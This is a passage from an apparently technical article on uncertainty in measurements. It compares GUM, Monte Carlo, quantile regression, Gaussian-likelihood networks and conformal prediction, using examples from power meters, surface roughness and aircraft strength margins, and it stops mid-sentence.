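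where X₁ and X₂ are the real and imaginary parts of the meter's reflection coefficient, a complex number that describes the reflected wave. Suppose the engineer measures both as zero, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005 and a Gaussian distribution.

The GUM method multiplies each standard uncertainty by the slope of the formula, and the slope of a square at zero is zero, so it gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. Adding higher-order terms corrects the standard uncertainty to 50 × 10⁻⁶, but the Gaussian interval runs from −98 × 10⁻⁶ to 98 × 10⁻⁶, and the negative half is physically impossible. Monte Carlo gives an estimate of 50 × 10⁻⁶ and a shortest 95% interval from 0 to 150 × 10⁻⁶.

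The exact distribution here is the exponential from the first section, with a mean and a standard deviation of 50 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1. The interval from −98 to 98 therefore covers only 86% of it, and the values it misses are all above 98. The new GUM amendment on nonlinear formulas would correct the estimate to 50, but a Gaussian interval around that would still extend down to −48.

In units of 10⁻⁶, the central 95% interval would run from 1.3 to 184 and exclude zero, the most probable value. The shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to 150, with the remaining 5% probability entirely above its upper end. An engineer who found the shortest interval for the amplitude of the reflected wave and then squared its ends would instead get 0.3 to 156.

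| Measured X₁ (X₂ = 0) | GUM, first order | GUM, higher order | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | −98 to 98 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | −96 to 296 | −119 to 319 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,515 to 3,485 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

(Shortest 95% intervals for δY, in units of 10⁻⁶.)

The methods agree more closely as the reflection grows, so someone who tests uncertainty software only on larger reflections would see nothing wrong with it. But JCGM points out that the range that interests the engineer is centred on zero, because a good meter reflects almost nothing.

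The failure can also be less obvious than an interval of zero width. In another of the Supplement's examples, a laboratory calibrates a 100-gram weight against a reference weight of the same nominal density. The effect of air buoyancy then cancels at the best estimates, and the first-order method ignores the uncertainty in all the densities. Its 95% interval is 0.21 mg wide, compared with 0.30 mg from Monte Carlo.

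### Five draws, or thirty-nine

With hundreds of thousands of draws, the randomness of the sampling hardly matters. It matters a great deal when each draw is expensive. The slot argument behind the iron ore's 15/17 then applies to any K independent draws from a continuous distribution, which leave K + 1 slots, each with a probability of 1/(K + 1) of holding the next draw. The interval from the r-th smallest draw to the s-th smallest consists of s − r slots, so

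$$P\big(y_{(r)} < Y_{\text{next}} < y_{(s)}\big) = \frac{s-r}{K+1}$$

With K draws, the widest interval available runs from the smallest draw to the largest and covers (K − 1)/(K + 1). For five draws this is 4/6, or 67%. Coverage of 90% requires 19 draws, 95% requires 39 and 99% requires 199.

These probabilities are averages over all possible samples. Stoudt and colleagues illustrate the difference with seven draws from a known skewed distribution. On average, each of the eight slots holds the next draw with probability 12.5%, but for their seven values the true probabilities ranged from 1.3% to 27.8%. The range of those values covered 94% of the distribution, compared with an average of 75% for samples of that size. Other samples can cover much less, and the range of five draws holds less than half of the distribution about 19% of the time.

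A laboratory with many draws can guard against an unlucky sample by moving the ends of the interval slightly outward. For 100,000 draws sorted from smallest to largest, JCGM suggests using the 2,420th and 97,581st values as the ends. That interval covers at least 95% of the distribution in at least 99% of runs, and its average coverage is only 95.16%.

An ensemble of neural networks is a small sample of this kind. Developers often train only five or ten networks, because each one needs a full training run. If they report the range of five predictions as the uncertainty, that range has a 67% chance of containing the prediction of a sixth network trained in the same way. No choice of quantiles can raise that chance without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. With a Gaussian assumption, five predictions are enough for a 95% interval, but it has to extend 3.04 standard deviations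 either side of the mean, with both the mean and the standard deviation calculated from those five predictions. An interval that extends the usual 1.96 standard deviations would have only an 85% chance of containing the sixth prediction.

All of this concerns the next network's mean prediction, not the scatter of individual cases. Suppose the mean predictions of five networks varied as the iron ore's average does, and new cases scattered around them as single determinations do. The range of the five mean predictions would then contain a new case only 22% of the time.

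If each network also outputs a distribution for individual cases, the developer can include the scatter by drawing thousands of values from each of the five and pooling them. The scatter of cases then no longer suffers from a shortage of draws, although the disagreement between networks still rests on five. Any error that all five share, for example because they learned from the same faulty labels, doesn't appear in the draws at all. (The section on blood pressure looks at how ensembles and dropout, a cheaper way to get many draws from one network, perform on real data.)

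### When the formula itself is uncertain

Supplement 1 takes the formula as given, which is reasonable for the power meter because its formula comes from physics. But some instruments now include a step learned from data. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes such a thermometer from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Thermocouples drift at high temperatures, so this one contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. A machine-learning algorithm detects from the signal when the metal starts to melt, and the instrument uses this to recalibrate itself.

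For such models, Adel and colleagues summarise seven requirements that NPL first proposed in 2021. The model must be flexible enough to capture the real relationship and must not overfit its training data, since an uncertainty statement cannot make up for a wrong model. The uncertainty has to include random effects, the uncertainty from having too little data in some region, and the uncertainty of the inputs, propagated through the model. The method should also be principled, meaning that it follows metrology's exact definitions, and scalable to large problems. Their main warning for anyone applying Supplement 1 is that propagating input uncertainties through a fixed model "ignores parameter uncertainty".

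Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II have since developed a procedure for networks that always return the same single number for the same inputs (*Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, 2025). They start from the GUM's condition that the uncertainty in the definition of the measurand, which includes the choice of formula, must be negligible compared with the other uncertainties. To check this for a network, they calibrate it as a laboratory would calibrate an instrument. They collect 30 cases for each of many reference values of the output, run the network on them, and compare the mean prediction with the reference. The difference is a bias, which they correct with a fitted straight line. The spread of the 30 predictions gives a standard uncertainty for the network. If it is too large, they improve the data or add more, and train again.

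Their test case is a circuit for measuring an unknown resistance R_X between 100 and 5,000 ohms, in which the exact formula is available for comparison:

$$R_X = R_c\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{V_0}{V_{CC}} + \frac{R_b}{R_a+R_b}$$

Here the other resistances and the two voltages are measured inputs. A network trained on 5,000 simulated cases had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 84 ohms, and at many reference values its standard uncertainty was close to the group's 1% target. A second network, trained on 490,000 cases, had a typical error of 17 ohms. When the group measured a real resistor with a nominal value of 1,100 ohms, only the second network's result agreed with the formula's within the stated uncertainties.

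The other case, the electrical output of a gas-and-steam power plant, has no usable formula. A network predicts the output from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and the vacuum in the condenser. Angrisani and colleagues found a standard uncertainty of 0.14% from the network and 0.77% from the inputs. They judged the network's contribution negligible and concluded that the GUM's condition held.

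That 0.14% is the uncertainty of the mean of 30 predictions. The 30 cases have different inputs, and the network's errors on them partly cancel in the mean, whereas a reading in use has only one error. Undoing the division by √30 gives 0.77%, the same size as the contribution from the inputs. Some of this larger figure reflects noise that the group had added to the data to imitate imperfect sensors, so adding it in full would count part of the input uncertainty twice. Even so, 0.14% is the uncertainty of an average and doesn't apply to a user's single reading, just as the uncertainty of the iron ore's average doesn't apply to one bottle.

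### Nested Monte Carlo

When the network's uncertainty is too large to ignore, the two parts have to be combined. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, do this with two layers of sampling. They write the network's output as

$$\hat h(X_1,\dots,X_N) = f^*(X_1,\dots,X_N) + E$$

where f* is the true relationship and E the network's error. Calibration removes the systematic part of E and supplies a distribution for the random part. The procedure is then:

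1. Draw M sets of inputs and run the network on each, as in Supplement 1.
2. For each of the M outputs, look up in the calibration results how uncertain the network is at that output value.
3. Draw Q values from the corresponding distribution around the output.
4. Pool all M × Q values and take the mean, the standard deviation and the shortest interval.

Q = 1 would be enough to give a valid sample from the combined distribution. Larger values of Q produce more sampled values from each run of the network, which helps when runs are slow. The power plant calculation could finish in under a second, while the battery calculation below took five to ten minutes.

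In the power plant case, the estimate was 451.0 MW, with standard uncertainties of 1.5 MW from the inputs and about 0.6 MW from the network. In the battery case, a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, estimated the charge remaining in a lithium-ion cell, which nobody can measure directly. It used 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The estimate was 85.8% of full charge, with standard uncertainties of 1.4 percentage points from the inputs and 0.3 from the network.

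| 95% interval (width) | Inputs only | Variances added, Gaussian assumed | Nested Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant output, MW | 448.3 to 453.4 (5.1) | 447.8 to 454.4 (6.6) | 448.0 to 454.1 (6.1) |
| Battery charge, % | 83.5 to 88.1 (4.6) | 83.0 to 88.6 (5.6) | 83.5 to 88.4 (4.9) |

Including the network's uncertainty widens the interval by 20% for the plant and 7% for the battery. In both cases the nested interval is narrower than the one that adds the variances and assumes a Gaussian. For the plant, the inputs-only interval has a half-width of 1.7 standard uncertainties, much closer to the 1.65 of a rectangular distribution than to the 1.96 of a Gaussian. The distribution therefore has short tails, which sampling accounts for automatically, and the Gaussian factor makes the interval too wide.

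There are reasons to doubt that the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The plant network had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 MW, but the nested interval extends only about 3 MW on either side of the estimate. If the network's errors in use were Gaussian and equally large, the interval would contain the true value about 48% of the time. The same calculation for the battery, whose network had an error of 2.69 percentage points, gives 64%.

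These figures are rough and may be too pessimistic. To imitate sensor noise, the group added 5% random noise to every input of the plant data. For air pressure, that is about 50 millibars, more than the whole range of pressures in the data, so a plant with good sensors might see smaller errors. But the network's 0.6 MW comes from the same calibration procedure as before, and it looks far too small to describe the error of one prediction. Angrisani and colleagues check the arithmetic by verifying that the combined standard uncertainty matches the sum of the variances and is stable for different M and Q. They do not report a check of coverage, which would count how many held-out cases fall inside their intervals.

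The procedure meets NPL's requirements for propagating the uncertainty in the inputs, and it needs little enough computation to be practical. It does worst at accounting for insufficient training data. Adel and colleagues want the uncertainty to grow when the inputs are unlike anything in the training set, but the calibration results depend only on the output value. An unfamiliar combination of temperature and humidity that produces a prediction of 451 MW therefore gets the same 0.6 MW uncertainty as a familiar combination with the same prediction. Networks that output distributions might do better here, but the group has left them to future work.

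### What the draws represent

Sampling removes the assumption about the output's shape, but the result still depends on the quality of the input distributions. JCGM says that these distributions "encode the knowledge and expertise of the metrologist", who is responsible for the final result. The power meter calculation above treated the errors in X₁ and X₂ as independent. If their correlation is 0.9, the upper end of the interval moves from 150 to 185, and the original interval covers only about 92%. The Supplement says that engineers sometimes have difficulty finding the correlation and suggests repeating the calculation with several trial values. For a learned model, the distribution of the network's error is another of these inputs, and usually the one with the least evidence behind it.

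A million draws can make such an interval look more reliable than it is, because they estimate the quantiles of the assigned distribution to several digits without showing that the distribution is right.

There is also the question of what the interval is aiming at. By the slot argument, it targets the next draw from the output's distribution. Stoudt and colleagues show with an extreme example that this can be very different from targeting the mean. They imagine a metrologist playing against Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punishes arrogance. The metrologist announces the probability wanted, and Nemesis supplies a distribution to sample from. For a central 95% interval, their recipe gives a quantity with three possible values:

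| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 47/64 |
| 64 | 1/64 |

The mean is 1.20, and most of it comes from the rare value of 64. The 2.5% quantile is 1/16 and the 97.5% quantile is 1/4, so the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.25. It contains 98.4% of all draws but not the mean, and taking more draws doesn't change this. The Supplement uses the average of the draws as its estimate, which would therefore lie far outside the interval.

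This distribution violates the Supplement's conditions, which require a continuous output, but distributions that meet them can have the same problem. For example, the mean of a lognormal distribution is also above its 97.5% quantile when the variable's logarithm has a standard deviation of 4. Stoudt and colleagues show that a Bayesian credible interval built for the mean contains the mean at close to the stated rate if the sample is large enough to include the rare value.

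The next draw is often the right target for a single measurement, but the wrong one for totals. A power company that adds up a year of hourly predictions needs the network's mean error, which the 95% intervals for individual hours do not provide. The company also can't assume that errors will cancel over the year, because the network may repeat the same error, such as predicting 1 MW too high on every hot afternoon.

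## Surface roughness predicted by quantiles and by a Gaussian model

The networks for the power plant and the battery each return one number, and the group in Naples calculated an uncertainty for it afterwards. A network can also learn to output an uncertainty with each prediction. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this with measurements of machined surfaces. One network outputs five quantiles, at 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. The other outputs the mean and standard deviation of a distribution that is assumed to be Gaussian.

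The networks predict three quantities, all in micrometres (µm). Ra is the average distance of the surface profile from its mean line, Rz is the average height from valley to peak, and RONt is the total departure of a round part from a perfect circle. The networks also predict the uncertainty that the laboratories reported for each quantity.

### How the team made the data

The measurements come from a stylus that traces the surface, two kinds of optical instrument, a roundness tester and a coordinate measuring machine. The inputs are the material, the filter settings, the length evaluated, whether the object is a reference specimen, and the other measured parameters where available. Having the other parameters makes the task easier, because Ra and Rz describe the same profile and you can estimate one fairly well from the other.

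Kucharski, Gapiński and colleagues describe an earlier version of the database, with 1,143 measurements, in *Machine Learning-Based Selection of Measurement Technique for Surface Metrology*. Each value of Ra is the average of 50 repeats, and a Monte Carlo calculation adds assumed instrument errors to it. The uncertainty is the distance from the mean of the draws to their 2.5% quantile, which is the half-width of a 95% interval. The 2025 study calls its uncertainties standard uncertainties. If it kept this calculation, a user who applied the usual coverage factor of k = 2 would get an interval twice as wide as it should be.

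In the pilot's example code, one of the assumed errors is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1 µm, and another is always 0.01 µm. Together they raise every reported Ra by 0.06 µm on average. Even if all 50 repeats agree exactly, they also produce a half-width of about 0.05 µm, which matches the uncertainty in the pilot's worked example. A network trained to predict such uncertainties therefore learns mostly the constants in the code.

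For the 2025 study, the team enlarged the data to about 40,000 rows by drawing existing rows at random, with replacement, and adding a little noise. The copies contain no new information about surfaces. Kucharski and colleagues state that they enlarged only the training data and kept copies out of the test set. But the test set has 11,820 rows, which is ten times the pilot's whole database and 30% of 39,400, as one would expect if the team had split the data after enlarging them. The team may instead have collected far more measurements since the pilot, which used a different mix of instruments. If copies did get into the test set, the results are weak evidence of how well the method predicts new surfaces. Even if none did, the test surfaces come from the same laboratories as the training surfaces, and Kucharski and colleagues name differences between laboratories as the main limit on their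 results.

### Learning a variance that no label contains

The Gaussian network outputs μ(x) and the logarithm of σ(x), which keeps σ positive. For each training case, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted Gaussian gives to the observed value y. This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L = \log\sigma + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \frac{\log 2\pi}{2}$$

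Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the network outputs for that case. The log σ term raises the loss when σ is large, and the squared term raises it when the error is large relative to σ. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training.

The training data contain values of y but no variances. The network learns a variance anyway because the first two terms pull σ in opposite directions. For a fixed error e = y − μ, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ is

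$$\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{e^2}{\sigma^3}$$

which is zero at σ = |e|. With an error of 0.3 µm, for example, and leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.20 for σ = 0.1, −0.70 for σ = 0.3 and 0.045 for σ = 1. The error on a new case is unknown, so the network has to connect σ to the inputs. Over many cases with similar inputs, the value of σ² that minimises the loss is the average of their squared errors. Valdenegro-Toro notes that this loss also goes by the name of variance attenuation, because a large variance reduces the weight of the squared error.

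The loss has no lower limit, because when μ equals a training value, the squared term is zero and the loss keeps falling as σ approaches zero. A network that has memorised its training cases will therefore predict uncertainties that are far too small for new ones. Developers can stop training early or set a minimum for σ, and in any case they should check σ against the errors on unseen data.

### When the errors are not Gaussian

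A reviewer of the paper asked what formally justifies this loss. Kucharski and colleagues answered that minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation under a Gaussian noise model, and that it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. Neither point shows that the errors in roughness are Gaussian.

The loss still does something useful when they are not. For given inputs, its expected value, apart from the constant, is

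$$\log\sigma + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathrm{E}(Y)-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is smallest when μ is the true mean and σ² the true variance, for any distribution with a finite variance. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, both outputs are right whatever the distribution's shape. But the quantiles a user calculates from them can still be wrong. For the exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a perfectly trained network would give a 90% interval from −0.64 to 2.64. This interval contains 92.9% of the values, and all the values it misses are above it.

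With limited data, large errors also cause trouble because the loss squares them. Suppose ten surfaces have the same inputs and these values of Ra, in µm:

0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 2.5

The Gaussian loss gives μ = 1.10 and σ = 0.49. Without the 2.5, σ would be 0.17, so a single rough surface almost triples it. The Gaussian's 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.47 and 1.73, and the lower one is well below every value in the list. Valdenegro-Toro also gives a loss based on the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and uses the absolute error instead of its square. For the same ten values, it gives quantiles of 0.50 and 1.40. Losses can also be based on Student's t-distribution, which can have even heavier tails, as the section on molecular energies explains.

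The real errors include some very large ones. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, but Kucharski and colleagues found values of 34 for Ra, 35 for Rz and 176 for RONt. These values alone don't refute the Gaussian model, because it lets σ differ from case to case. If 8% of the cases had Gaussian errors with the same σ and the other 92% had no error, the excess kurtosis would also be about 34. A better test is to divide each error by the σ predicted for that case and look at the tails of the resulting distribution.

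### The pinball loss

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, for linear models. For the quantile at level τ and a prediction q, the pinball loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9, the loss for an under-prediction is nine times the loss for an over-prediction of the same size. If the true roughness is 1.0 µm, a prediction of 0.8 µm gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a prediction of 1.2 µm gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

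To see why the minimum is the quantile, imagine raising q by a tiny amount. The loss falls at rate τ for every value above q and rises at rate 1 − τ for every value below it. For a continuous distribution F, the expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathrm{E}\big(L_\tau(Y,q)\big) = -\tau\,\big(1-F(q)\big) + (1-\tau)\,F(q) = F(q) - \tau$$

The loss falls as q increases while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above τ, so it is smallest where F(q) = τ. At τ = 0.5, the loss penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, and the prediction that minimizes it is the median.

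Here is the total pinball loss at τ = 0.9 for the ten roughness values:

| Prediction q (µm) | Loss from values above | Loss from values below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| 1.3 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Every prediction from 1.3 to 2.5 has the same total loss, because raising the prediction within this range increases the loss on the nine lower values by exactly as much as it reduces the loss on the one higher value. The ten values alone can't determine the 90% quantile more precisely. Replacing 2.5 with 25 would leave 1.3 among the best predictions but raise the mean from 1.10 to 3.35.

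A developer trains a model to predict several quantiles at once by adding up their pinball losses. The resulting interval can extend further above the median than below it.

### Coverage, width and accuracy

The table gives the coverage of the quantile network's intervals on the test set, with their average width in µm in brackets. The last column is for 90% intervals after a conformal correction, which sets the width using errors on held-out data. The next section discusses this correction.

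| Quantity | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval | 90%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra | 58.3% (0.40) | 88.5% (0.77) | 98.3% (1.21) | 90.5% (0.67) |
| Rz | 10.0% (1.27) | 18.9% (2.36) | 30.2% (3.68) | 90.1% (3.05) |
| RONt | 6.0% (0.016) | 10.3% (0.030) | 15.1% (0.047) | 89.9% (0.000003) |

The 90% intervals for the reported uncertainties of Ra, Rz and RONt covered 31%, 66% and 15%. Of the six predicted quantities, only Ra itself reached the claimed coverage, and its intervals were much wider than necessary. One possible reason is that the team added noise to the training inputs, which makes the training task harder than the test.

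Kucharski and colleagues write that the correction restored coverage "with modest width inflation", but the corrected intervals are narrower in all three cases. For Rz, they are 17% narrower yet cover three times as many values, so the original intervals must have been in the wrong place. The team reports an average pinball loss of 2.50 µm for Rz over the quantile levels. Those levels average 0.5, so if all the outputs are about the same distance from the true value, on the same side, the average loss is half that distance, and the typical miss is about 5 µm. A separate network that the team trained to predict only a single value of Rz had an average error of 0.93 µm.

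The 30% coverage looks more like a fault in training than a weakness of quantile regression. Each output normally includes a constant that training can shift up or down. At the minimum of the pinball loss, about 5% of the training values are below the 5% output and about 5% are above the 95% output, since otherwise a shift would lower the loss. Coverage this low means that training stopped far from the minimum or that the test cases differ greatly from the training cases. The second is unlikely, because the separate network gave good results on Rz.

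The result for RONt probably comes from the way the database records missing values. In the example rows that Kucharski and colleagues print, instruments that don't measure roundness have a RONt of 0. Only 186 of the 11,820 test rows come from the roundness tester or the coordinate measuring machine. The other rows make up 98.4% of the test set, and if they all contain zeros, a method can reach 90% coverage without its intervals containing a single real measurement of roundness. The corrected interval is about 3 picometres wide, far narrower than an atom. The original intervals were wider but typically missed the value by about 0.05 µm.

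For accuracy, the study reports the results of separate networks that predict one value for one quantity:

| Quantity | Average error (µm) | Root-mean-square error (µm) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.982 |
| Rz | 0.93 | 1.56 | 0.985 |
| RONt | 0.0014 | 0.013 | 0.992 |

A single network that predicted all six quantities at once did much worse, with an R² (the share of the variance that the predictions explain) of 0.63 for Ra. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, roughly halved the average error for Ra and Rz compared with the separate networks. The small error for RONt again includes all the zeros. If nearly all the error comes from the 186 real measurements, their average error is about 0.09 µm.

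Kucharski and colleagues do not report coverage or widths for the Gaussian network, so their study doesn't show which of the two approaches gives better intervals. The point predictions allow a rough guess at the interval widths from a Gaussian with one constant σ. If σ equals the root-mean-square error, the 90% interval for Ra extends 0.61 µm either side of the prediction, compared with 0.34 µm for the corrected interval. For Rz, the Gaussian interval extends 2.56 µm and the corrected one 1.53 µm. The corrected intervals may use a different predictor, but Gaussian intervals are usually wider when a few large errors inflate σ. A network that varies σ from case to case could do better.

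The predicted measurement uncertainties are no substitute for either. The correlation between the reported uncertainty that a network predicts and the size of the actual prediction error is −0.05 for Ra and 0.03 for Rz. The reported figure describes how well a laboratory knows the average of 50 readings, and a network that has never seen those readings makes errors of a different kind. (For RONt the correlation is 0.79, but rows without a roundness measurement would have both a tiny error and a tiny uncertainty, which is enough to produce a high correlation.)

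### What quantile regression still assumes

Quantile regression avoids assuming a shape, but it needs data close to the quantile. For n independent values without any inputs, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}$$

where f(q) is the density at the quantile. In the tails f is small, so the error is large. With 1,000 values from a Gaussian, it is 0.04 standard deviations for the median, 0.07 for the 95% quantile, 0.12 for the 99% quantile and 0.30 for the 99.9% quantile, which has only one value in a thousand above it. Someone who knows that the distribution is Gaussian can estimate the 99.9% quantile from the mean and standard deviation with an error of 0.08. That fourfold gain is the reward for a correct assumption about the shape, and a wrong assumption can easily cost more.

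A network needs still more data to estimate a quantile, because it has to learn how the quantile changes with the inputs. Copied rows add no new information. Although the upper 5% of 40,000 rows is 2,000 rows, the upper 5% of the pilot's 1,143 measurements is only 57, and those are spread over several materials and instruments.

The model also has to be flexible enough to follow the quantile. A straight line fitted to a curved 95% quantile will be too high for some inputs and too low for others, even if the overall coverage is right. But a network that is too flexible can memorise the training values and set all five outputs equal to each value, which reduces every pinball loss to zero and leaves intervals with no width.

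Finally, new surfaces have to resemble those in the training data, and even then coverage is not guaranteed. Minimizing the loss puts the intended share of training values below each predicted quantile. The method does not ensure the same share for new surfaces, so a developer has to measure coverage on separate data.

### Quantiles that cross

The Gaussian network's quantiles are always in the right order because μ + zσ increases with z, but five separately learned quantiles can cross. If a network predicts 1.20 µm for the 90% quantile and 1.15 µm for the 95% quantile, its outputs imply a probability of −5% that the roughness lies between 1.15 and 1.20 µm. Crossings are most likely where data are scarce and where the quantiles are close together.

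Kucharski and colleagues added a mild penalty to the loss for outputs in the wrong order. With a weight λ, such a penalty can take the form

$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; q_k - q_{k+1}\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the predicted quantiles are in the right order. It makes crossing less common, but quantiles can still cross, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

Another remedy is to sort the outputs after prediction, which never increases the total pinball loss. The loss for each output is τ(y − q) plus the amount, if any, by which q exceeds y. Sorting changes only the sum of the products τq, which is subtracted in the total loss and is largest when the highest levels go with the highest outputs. In the example, swapping 1.20 and 1.15 lowers the loss by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, whatever the true value is.

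A developer can also prevent crossing by having the network output the lowest quantile and four positive steps, each the exponential of an ordinary output. An error in the lowest quantile then shifts all the others unless the steps compensate for it. Neither sorting nor positive steps make the quantiles accurate. Frequent crossing suggests poor estimates, so a developer should count the crossings before sorting the outputs.

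### Between and beyond the five quantiles

Five quantiles, even if exact, leave much of a distribution undetermined. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles are 0.05, 0.11, 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00. They give the probability between neighbouring quantiles, but not how it is spread there or how the remaining 5% is spread above 3.00. From these quantiles alone, the chance of a value above 5 could be anything from zero to 5%. A mean and standard deviation of 1 limit that chance to at most 5.9%, so for this question the five quantiles are hardly more informative than those two numbers.

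The quantiles don't determine the mean either. If the roughness can't be negative, the mean is at least 0.59, its value when all the probability is at the lower end of each gap between quantiles. Without a known maximum roughness, the mean has no upper limit, because the top 5% of values can be arbitrarily large. If the roughness can't exceed 10, the mean is at most 1.86. A buyer who needs the average roughness of a large batch would have to assume a shape for the distribution between and beyond the quantiles, or train a separate output for the mean. The same is true of a variance, which the section on blood pressure derives from quantiles.

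Estimating quantiles between the ones a model predicts also requires an assumption. The 50% intervals in the results above use the 25% and 75% quantiles. Kucharski and colleagues do not include these two among the five quantiles they list, or explain how they obtained them. Straight-line interpolation between the listed quantiles would make the average 50% interval for Ra 0.48 µm wide instead of the reported 0.40 µm.

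Most laboratories state a 95% interval, which requires the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Both lie beyond the network's outermost outputs. Kucharski and colleagues chose their levels to approximate the 90–95% coverage usual in metrology, but the five outputs directly give only an 80% and a 90% interval. With a Gaussian tail, the 95% interval would be 1.19 times as wide as the 90% interval. But for Ra, the average width of the network's 90% interval is 1.57 times that of its 80% interval, compared with 1.28 times for a Gaussian, so a factor of 1.19 is probably too small for extending the network's intervals to 95%.

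## Strength margins of aircraft parts and intervals from held-out errors

In the roughness study, only the intervals whose width the team set from errors on held-out data came close to their claimed coverage for all three quantities. This approach works with any model and needs no assumed distribution or trained quantiles. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it for a neural network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft fuselage are to failure. The work is a collaboration between Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid.

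In a typical fuselage, ring-shaped frames and lengthwise stringers stiffen a thin skin. For each region and manoeuvre, stress engineers need a reserve factor, which expresses how far the part is from failing. It is usually the load the part can carry divided by the load it has to carry. Lacasa and colleagues use a logarithmic scale from 0 (extreme risk of failure) to 5 (extremely low risk). Their network is meant to be a surrogate model, a fast approximation that can replace slow simulations and wind-tunnel tests. It takes 26 inputs, which describe the manoeuvre and the loads on the region, and predicts a reserve factor for each of six ways to fail, such as column buckling and shear failure of a panel.

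The error is the true reserve factor minus the predicted one, e = y − ŷ. Negative errors are the dangerous ones, because the part is closer to failure than predicted.

For one failure mode, the predictions have an R² of 0.999 on a test set of about a million cases, but a few errors are very large. Lacasa and colleagues fitted three standard distributions to the errors, and statistical tests rejected all of them. The Gaussian and the Laplace give too few large errors, and the Cauchy, which has such heavy tails that its variance is undefined, gives far too many. Johnson's SU distribution, which has four parameters, passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but that test gives less weight to the tails than the Anderson–Darling test. When the group sorted the errors by reserve factor, even Johnson's distribution failed for the highest reserve factors. A rule like μ ± 1.96σ is hard to justify for such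 errors, so the group took quantiles directly from the errors.

### Fixed and varying widths

Lacasa and colleagues divide the data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, find the quantiles of its errors on the calibration set, and measure coverage on the validation set. They also propose a check on the split. Within each group of cases that share categories such as frame and stringer, they compare the distance from each test case to its nearest training case with the distances between training cases. A test case that is unusually far away is isolated, and one that is unusually close makes the test too easy. They accept a split if at least 95% of the test cases fall between these extremes. A check like this could have caught the copied rows in the roughness data.

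Their global interval has the same width for every case, running from the prediction ŷ plus the 2.5% quantile of the errors to ŷ plus the 97.5% quantile. The group stabilizes the quantiles with the bootstrap, which draws many samples from the errors with replacement and recalculates the quantile each time. In a worked example for a 90% interval, the 5% quantile is −0.0432 and its bootstrap range is −0.0548 to −0.0353, so they use the midpoint, −0.045. The same steps give 0.048 at the upper end, so a prediction of 1.20 has an interval from 1.155 to 1.248. A more cautious version uses the outer ends of the bootstrap ranges, which gives 1.145 to 1.259.

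Intervals of a fixed width don't reflect the large differences in error between cases. The errors are more spread out at high reserve factors than at low ones, and four of the stringers have much more scatter than the rest. The group therefore also calculates quantiles separately for different ranges of the reserve factor, or of one input such as a load.

| 95% interval | Confidence limits for the measured coverage |
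|---|---|
| Same width for every case | 94.63% to 95.44% |
| Width varies with the reserve factor | 94.77% to 95.56% |
| Width varies with one load | 94.68% to 95.09% |

All three results agree with the claimed 95%. The confidence limits, also from the bootstrap, are about as narrow as one would expect if the validation cases were independent (11,000 for the top two rows and 43,000 for the bottom one). But many cases probably share a panel or a manoeuvre, which may make their errors similar, so the real uncertainty in the coverage could be larger.

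An interval that varies with the reserve factor also poses a practical difficulty. Lacasa and colleagues sometimes describe it in terms of the true reserve factor and sometimes in terms of the predicted one, but only the predicted one is available for a new part.

### Split conformal prediction

The measured coverage is evidence about one network and one dataset. Split conformal prediction uses the same kind of calibration set but comes with a mathematical guarantee, for any model and any number of calibration cases above a small minimum. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory from the 1990s onwards, and Harris and colleagues include it among their model-independent methods. The procedure has five steps:

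1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that is large when the model's output fits an observed value badly. The simplest is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|.
3. Calculate the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a claimed probability of 1 − α, calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score is the corrected quantile, Q.
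5. For a new case, include every value y whose score would be no larger than Q. With the absolute error, this gives ŷ ± Q.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and no two scores are equal, then

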